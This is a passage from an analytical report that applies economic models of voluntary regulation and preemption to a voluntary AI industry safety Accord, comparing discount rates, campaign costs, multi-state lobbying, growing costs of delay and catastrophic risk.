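The Accord's first deadlines fall around the new year, and a law might follow a broken promise about two years later, by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's junior debt trades at a yield of about 8.5 percent, which gives a δ of 0.85 over two years. The companies would then keep a promise of up to 0.14. If they expect the race to be decided before a law could arrive, δ might be only 0.2, and they would keep a promise of up to 0.07.

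The Accord probably requires about 0.1. It requires an outside audit, as the FRONTIER Act does, but not published findings, incident reports to the government or continuing access for an outside verifier. Patient companies should therefore keep it, and companies that think the race will soon be over should comply as little as they can get away with. Neither kind would keep a promise to slow down unilaterally. This matches Anthropic's decision in February, but I would not count it as a successful prediction, because the February evidence helped to set the numbers.

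Advocates would still campaign for the federal law if the companies kept the Accord. Even with a voluntary effort of 0.1 in place, a campaign would bring advocates 0.05 on average, more than twice its cost. Volunteering 0.1 and still facing the law costs the companies 0.030, compared with 0.0225 if they volunteer nothing.

Baron's model gives the companies a better reason to sign. Because Trump can veto a federal law, an agreement that gives him a reason to veto it can be worth more to them than one that satisfies advocates. Signing is worthwhile if it cuts the law's chance of passing from 0.25 to below about 0.16. That seems possible, because Trump can now point to an arrangement that carries his name. Of the models in this report, Baron's fits the Accord best, and it also explains why the companies promised so much less than the law's supporters want.

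### Where the models fit badly

The models usually have one lawmaker, while AI companies face Congress, the European Commission and dozens of states. A company that runs one safety program for all its customers pays for its effort once, but can use it to discourage every bill. Suppose four states each have a 12 percent chance of passing a law that requires a safety effort of 0.3, and a campaign in each state costs advocates 0.02. If companies faced only one of these states, they would volunteer at most 0.10, less than the 0.13 needed to deter a campaign. With all four, the chance of at least one law is 40 percent, so companies would volunteer up to 0.19, and 0.13 is enough to deter campaigns in every state.

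The result reverses if one national group can pay 0.02 once and campaign in all four states. Keeping it out would take 0.25, more than companies will give. Advocates with national funding, such as Public First, are closer to this case. Local campaigns that start from nothing in each state are closer to the earlier case, so companies may be better able to prevent those.

In the running example an industry chooses between voluntary effort and a fight, but the companies that signed the Accord also lobby. The models of Baron and of de Bettignies and Robinson both allow this. AI companies have a further reason to do both, because their pledges and their lobbying can have different audiences. The Accord is addressed to the president, while much of the lobbying concerns Congress. Investors are another audience. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, in its S-1, plays down both the dangers of AI and its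 own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Advocates can read the filing too, which gives them a reason to expect less from the company's pledges.

The cost of safety effort also changes quickly, while the models treat it as a fixed cost that the industry pays once. Anthropic earned about 3.6 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first. If the cost of a month's delay grows in proportion to revenue, keeping a promise to pause cost more than three times as much in the third quarter as in the first. The penalties in the FRONTIER Act are fixed in dollars, so they would shrink relative to that cost. The threat of such penalties therefore weakens as the industry grows, even if the chance of passage stays the same.

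Catastrophic harm is the hardest feature to fit into these models. In the running example, each unit of effort has a known value to the public and none to the industry. But a catastrophe would also ruin the company that caused it, so a company might restrain itself even with no law in prospect. Models disagree about whether it would. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough risk makes both firms slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which uses "preemption" to mean getting ahead of a rival, concludes that the risk does not make a firm wait. A catastrophe would harm the firm whether it or its rival caused it, so the risk cancels out when the firm compares leading with following.

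Much of the disagreement depends on whether a firm expects its own restraint to change what its rival does. If the firm expects this, the danger alone can lead it to make voluntary safety efforts, and a study that looked only at regulatory threats would attribute too much of that effort to the law. If not, firms will race even toward a danger they fear, and a modest federal threat can produce only a small effort by comparison.

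An accident at one company also raises the threat of regulation for all the others, as Bhopal did for the chemical industry. The running example uses the industry's average effort, but legislators respond to the worst case. OpenAI's July breach strengthened the argument for a law that would also bind Google and Meta, whose agents were not involved. A company deciding how much safety effort to volunteer must therefore consider how careful its least careful competitor is, which it usually cannot find out.
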